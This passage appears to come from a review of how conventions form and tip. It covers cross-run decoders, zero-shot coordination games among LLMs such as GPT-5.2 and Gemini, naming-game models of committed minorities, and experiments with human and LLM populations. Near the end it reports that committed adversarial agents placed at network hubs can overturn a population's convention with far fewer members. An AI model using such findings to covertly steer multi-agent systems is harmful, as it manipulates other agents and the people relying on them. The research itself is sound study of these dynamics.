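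If the runs had differed only in which symbol they used for each of the four sectors, agents from different runs would have agreed on one sector in four on average, and renaming the symbols would have fixed the rest. Chauhan and Bera searched for the best renaming for each pair of runs, but it recovered only about 17% of the gap, and a control that scrambled the match recovered 9%. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best renaming they could construct.

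The symbols reflected the sector, the direction in which the vehicle should steer and, to a lesser extent, its distance from the goal and the time elapsed. Chauhan and Bera fitted a decoder, a program that guesses the sector from the symbol, to each run. On the run it was fitted to, the decoder was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always naming the most common sector. On other runs it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after the symbols were renamed. So a symbol alone carries some information about the sector, but a decoder from another run can't extract it.

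A theorem in the same paper predicts that, under certain conditions, the best possible codes differ only in their names, though the renaming may depend on the situation. The experiment couldn't test this properly because vehicles usually reached the goal so quickly that two of the four situations supplied little data per pair of runs, about nine steps in one and two in the other. Renaming separately for each situation therefore fitted noise and did worse than using one renaming for all.

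### Strangers that share a language

Language models start with words that already have meanings, so "on" and "off" are not interchangeable to them the way ka and mo are. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests whether this helps, using a game much like the lamp game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, with no penalty. She can also remove the wall between them for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, and the pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

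| Alice's choice | Bob shares her code | Bob is equally likely to use either code |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | 0 on average if he guesses, 0.5 if he declines |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

Alice should remove the wall when she plays with a stranger. Several leading models signalled with the light instead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "light on" for the cat because turning on a light is an action and the cat was the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that "light on" naturally meant the dog, because a light is a warning. Gemini always used its own code, so it coordinated well with itself but badly with others. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played the best strategy for strangers. More reasoning made some models remove the wall less often and others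 more often.

When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the games where it left the wall in place, it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light.

Shared words did help when they suggested the same code to everyone. In a simplified card game with two equally good codes, programs written by different models almost always worked together, because the models all paired letters and numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that ignore such labels can only get a safer, smaller reward. But alphabetical order is an unreliable guide because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

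*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on tests of Schelling's salience, in which players try to give the same answer without communicating. The score uses the formula for conventionality, multiplied by the number of options. When asked only to pick an answer, the models agreed more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when they were told to coordinate, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. The models' initial agreement may therefore come more from similar habits than from reasoning about a partner. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b didn't coordinate better when it reasoned for longer, and often ended up choosing the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. Asking models for the answer most culturally relevant to people brought them to the human level or above.

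Developers can also agree on how their agents should treat strangers. Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to the agents' prompts to avoid any convention they could replace with an equivalent one. With this instruction, the agents consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

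### Are separate runs strange enough?

Most tests with strangers use one team's code and change only the random starting point. Agents built by different teams could differ in ways that these tests miss. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this for Other-Play in Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They made 22 versions of the training program, varying features such as the type of network, its initial weights and how the learning rate changed. They kept the 11 whose agents did well with their own training partners and trained eight runs of each. Strangers from the same version scored 4.89 on average and strangers from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the uncertainty.

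This supports the usual test, but only for one game and one training method, and the same researchers wrote all the versions. Other-Play also aims to remove the arbitrary choices that separate teams would be most likely to make differently. For language models, a test between copies can be much too easy, as Gemini's cat-and-dog code shows.

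## Can a committed minority overturn or block a common code?

Agents in the naming game drop a word as soon as another one succeeds. Suppose a population has settled on "mo", but a few agents, called a committed minority, always say "ka", and nobody can tell them apart from the rest. If the population is finite, it will eventually switch to "ka", because unanimous "ka" is the only state it can never leave. The switch may happen within a few dozen rounds or take too long for anyone to observe.

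### The tipping point in the naming game

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a well-mixed population with two words. Let p be the share of agents committed to ka. Among the other agents, let x be the share of the population with only ka, y the share with only mo, and z the share with both. With N games per unit of time,

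dx/dt = −xy + z² + xz + (3/2)pz

dy/dt = −xy + z² + yz − py.

The last term in each equation describes meetings with committed agents. Without these terms, the equations are those of the ordinary naming game. An agent that knows only mo learns ka if the committed agent speaks, which happens in half of their meetings. An agent that knows both words drops mo if the committed agent speaks or if it says ka itself, so it drops mo in three quarters of their meetings.

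The committed agents therefore keep producing agents that know both words, and the majority keeps winning most of them back to mo. If s is the share of the population that knows mo, alone or with ka, these two forces balance when

p = 2(1 − s)(s² + s − 1) / (1 + s),

and the share that knows only mo is then s². For small p, two values of s satisfy the equation. One is a stable state in which mo dominates. The other is an unstable balance from which the population can tip either way.

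| Committed to ka | Only mo, stable state | Only mo, unstable balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |

With no committed agents, the unstable balance is an exact tie between the two words. As the committed group grows, the stable and unstable balances move towards each other, and they meet when the group makes up 9.79% of the population. Above that size, neither remains and mo disappears. Just below the threshold, about 65% of agents still know only mo, so an observer would see little sign that the convention was close to collapse.

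Below the threshold, the population abandons the old convention only if a run of chance events pushes it past the unstable equilibrium. The average time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold, the time to switch grows only logarithmically. Xie and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations on sparse random networks, where the threshold was slightly lower.

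A minority too small to overturn the convention still causes games to fail. With 5% of agents committed to ka, about 13% of games fail for as long as mo remains the convention.

The 10% threshold depends on the model's rules. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts it at about 7% when only the hearer deletes words after a success. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two parameters to the model and still found a threshold. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that a very small minority can overturn a convention if agents seldom change their views. This happens because agents that seldom settle on one word after a success also do little to restore the old one.

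### Two committed groups

Now suppose a share q of the population is committed to mo, which adds −qx to the first equation and (3/2)qz to the second. Consensus is then impossible because both words always have speakers. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, worked out what happens instead.

If the two groups are equally large and each makes up less than 16.23% (√10 − 3) of the population, whichever word was dominant at the start stays dominant. If they are larger, the population settles into an even split between the two words. The table uses their formulas for populations that start with mo.

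| Committed to each word | Others with only mo | Others with only ka | Others with both | Successful games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 4% | 10% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 14% | 57.2% |

In a finite population, chance can still change which word is dominant. In simulations with committed groups of 15.4% on each side, just under the limit, the population switched back and forth between ka and mo.

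A group committed to ka can permanently tip the population away from mo if the agents committed to mo make up less than 16.23% of it. The ka group has to be larger by a margin that shrinks from 9.79 percentage points when no agents are committed to mo to zero when 16.23% are. In one simulated network of 200 agents with about six partners each, mo was still dominant after 2,500 time steps when 10% were committed to each side. With 12.5% committed to ka, ka took over within 250 steps. If more than 16.23% are committed to mo, there is no tipping point, and adding committed ka agents increases ka's use only gradually.

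The limit for equal groups also depends on the rules. It is 20% on each side in the similar model of *Encouraging moderation* (2012), where agents that know both words influence nobody.

### Tipping a convention among people

Before 2018, estimates of the critical share in human societies came from models and observation and ranged from 10% to 40%. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured it with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. As in the earlier face-naming experiment, players met random partners and tried to type the same name for a picture. A match earned $0.10 and a mismatch cost $0.10. Once all players, or all but one or two, were using the same name, the researchers' confederates, who appeared to be ordinary players, all began typing a different one. They used names such as "Mary" that had often become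 the shared name in earlier experiments, so that the new name would be no worse than the old.

Each of five trials compared two groups of the same size, one with less than 25% confederates and the other with at least 25%.

| Confederates | Other players using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| up to 21% | 6% on average |
| 25–27% | 72–100% |
| 31% | 100% |

In one trial, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success. The experiment can't place the threshold more precisely than between 21% and 25%, because one person is 3–5% of such a group.

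Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which an agent says the word it has heard most often in its last M games as hearer. They estimated M from the earlier experiment, where values of around 12 predicted about 80% of players' choices. Suppose 32% of the words that agents hear are ka. An agent that remembers 12 words and breaks ties at random then says ka about 10% of the time. To keep ka at 32% of all words when only 10% of ordinary agents say it, 24.2% of the population has to be committed. The required minority is largest at this share of ka, so any minority above 24.2% goes on to win. Simulations with 1,000 to 100,000 agents gave the same threshold.

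Longer memories make a convention harder to overturn. In the simulations, the share of committed agents needed is just above 10% for a memory of four words and about 40% for a memory of 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) gives about 31% for a memory of 25. If agents value the new word twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can tip the population. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold, and that people's attachment to real customs may create more resistance.

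### From 2% to 67% in language models

Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test on populations of language models. Every agent started with a memory full of successes with one of two letters, and the committed agents always played the other. The smallest committed group that overturned a convention was one agent in 48 (2%), in a population of Llama 3 agents. For Llama 2, the required group was as large as 16 agents in 24 (67%), which is a majority.

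Memory length can't explain this range. By the calculation above, agents that repeated the word they had heard most often would give way to a committed minority of about 11% if they remembered three games, as the Llama 3 agents did, and 16.5% if they remembered five, as the others did. Most of the difference must come from how each model responds to particular letters. It took more committed agents to overturn a convention on the strong letter, which a population tends to choose by itself, than one on the weak letter. A model's bias has much the same effect as the unequal payoffs in the human model.

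The range also depends partly on the design. For every model except Llama 3, the committed agents had only 30 population rounds to succeed, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. With only 24 or 48 agents, chance may sometimes have helped a minority that would fail in a larger population.

### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro and colleagues tested 10,000 agents on their four graphs, using the stored word probabilities of four models. They defined the critical fraction as the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the two graphs with unequal numbers of partners, they placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions, or at the positions with the fewest partners. The table gives medians over all models, word pairs and directions.

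| Position of committed agents | Strong hubs: critical fraction | Strong hubs: share of places in games | Weak hubs: critical fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% |
| Fewest partners | 34.9% | about 17% | 15.4% |

The third column is calculated from the agents' numbers of partners. If the simulation picks links at random, an agent plays in proportion to its number of partners, so the best-connected agents play about six times as often as the average agent, and the least connected about half as often. In all three positions, the critical group fills about a sixth of the places in games. This suggests that committed agents matter in proportion to how often they play, but the figures are medians over very different cases, so the pattern may not hold in each one. Attackers who take over the hubs need only a sixth as many agents as attackers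 at random positions.

With committed agents at random positions, sparse graphs were usually easier to tip than well-mixed populations, but not for every model.

| Model | Convention under attack | Four random partners each | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ | strong | 42.2% | 43.5% |
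| QwQ | weak | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | strong | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | weak | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A minority can probably gain local footholds on a sparse graph. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone has four partners, about 7% of the others have at least two committed partners and hear the new word in half their games or more. In a well-mixed population, everyone hears it from committed agents equally often. The pattern reverses for Llama's strong conventions, perhaps because a patch that switches to the weak word tends to switch back by itself. The graph made no consistent difference for QwQ's strong conventions or Llama's weak ones.

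Some conventions collapse without any committed agents. Llama populations that began in full agreement on "short" switched to "tall" on every graph, and those that began with "her" switched to "his" on the three sparse graphs but not when well-mixed. This fits the calculations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, where agreement on the weak word is unstable for most Llama pairs. In six of the nine other Llama pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the weak convention on the graphs with hubs.

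At the other extreme, 27 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested required at least 95% of the population to be committed before the convention was overturned. In seven of these, all with committed agents in the least connected positions, the convention lasted until every agent was committed to the other word.

### Detours through a third word

These experiments on language models gave the agents only two words. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that extra conventions let a minority move a population between two established ones indirectly, which changes how large the minority must be. Suppose, for example, that it takes 30% of the population to move everyone from mo to ka, but only 10% to move them from mo to zu and 10% to move them from zu to ka. The same 10% could then replace mo with ka by saying zu until the population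 switched, then saying ka.
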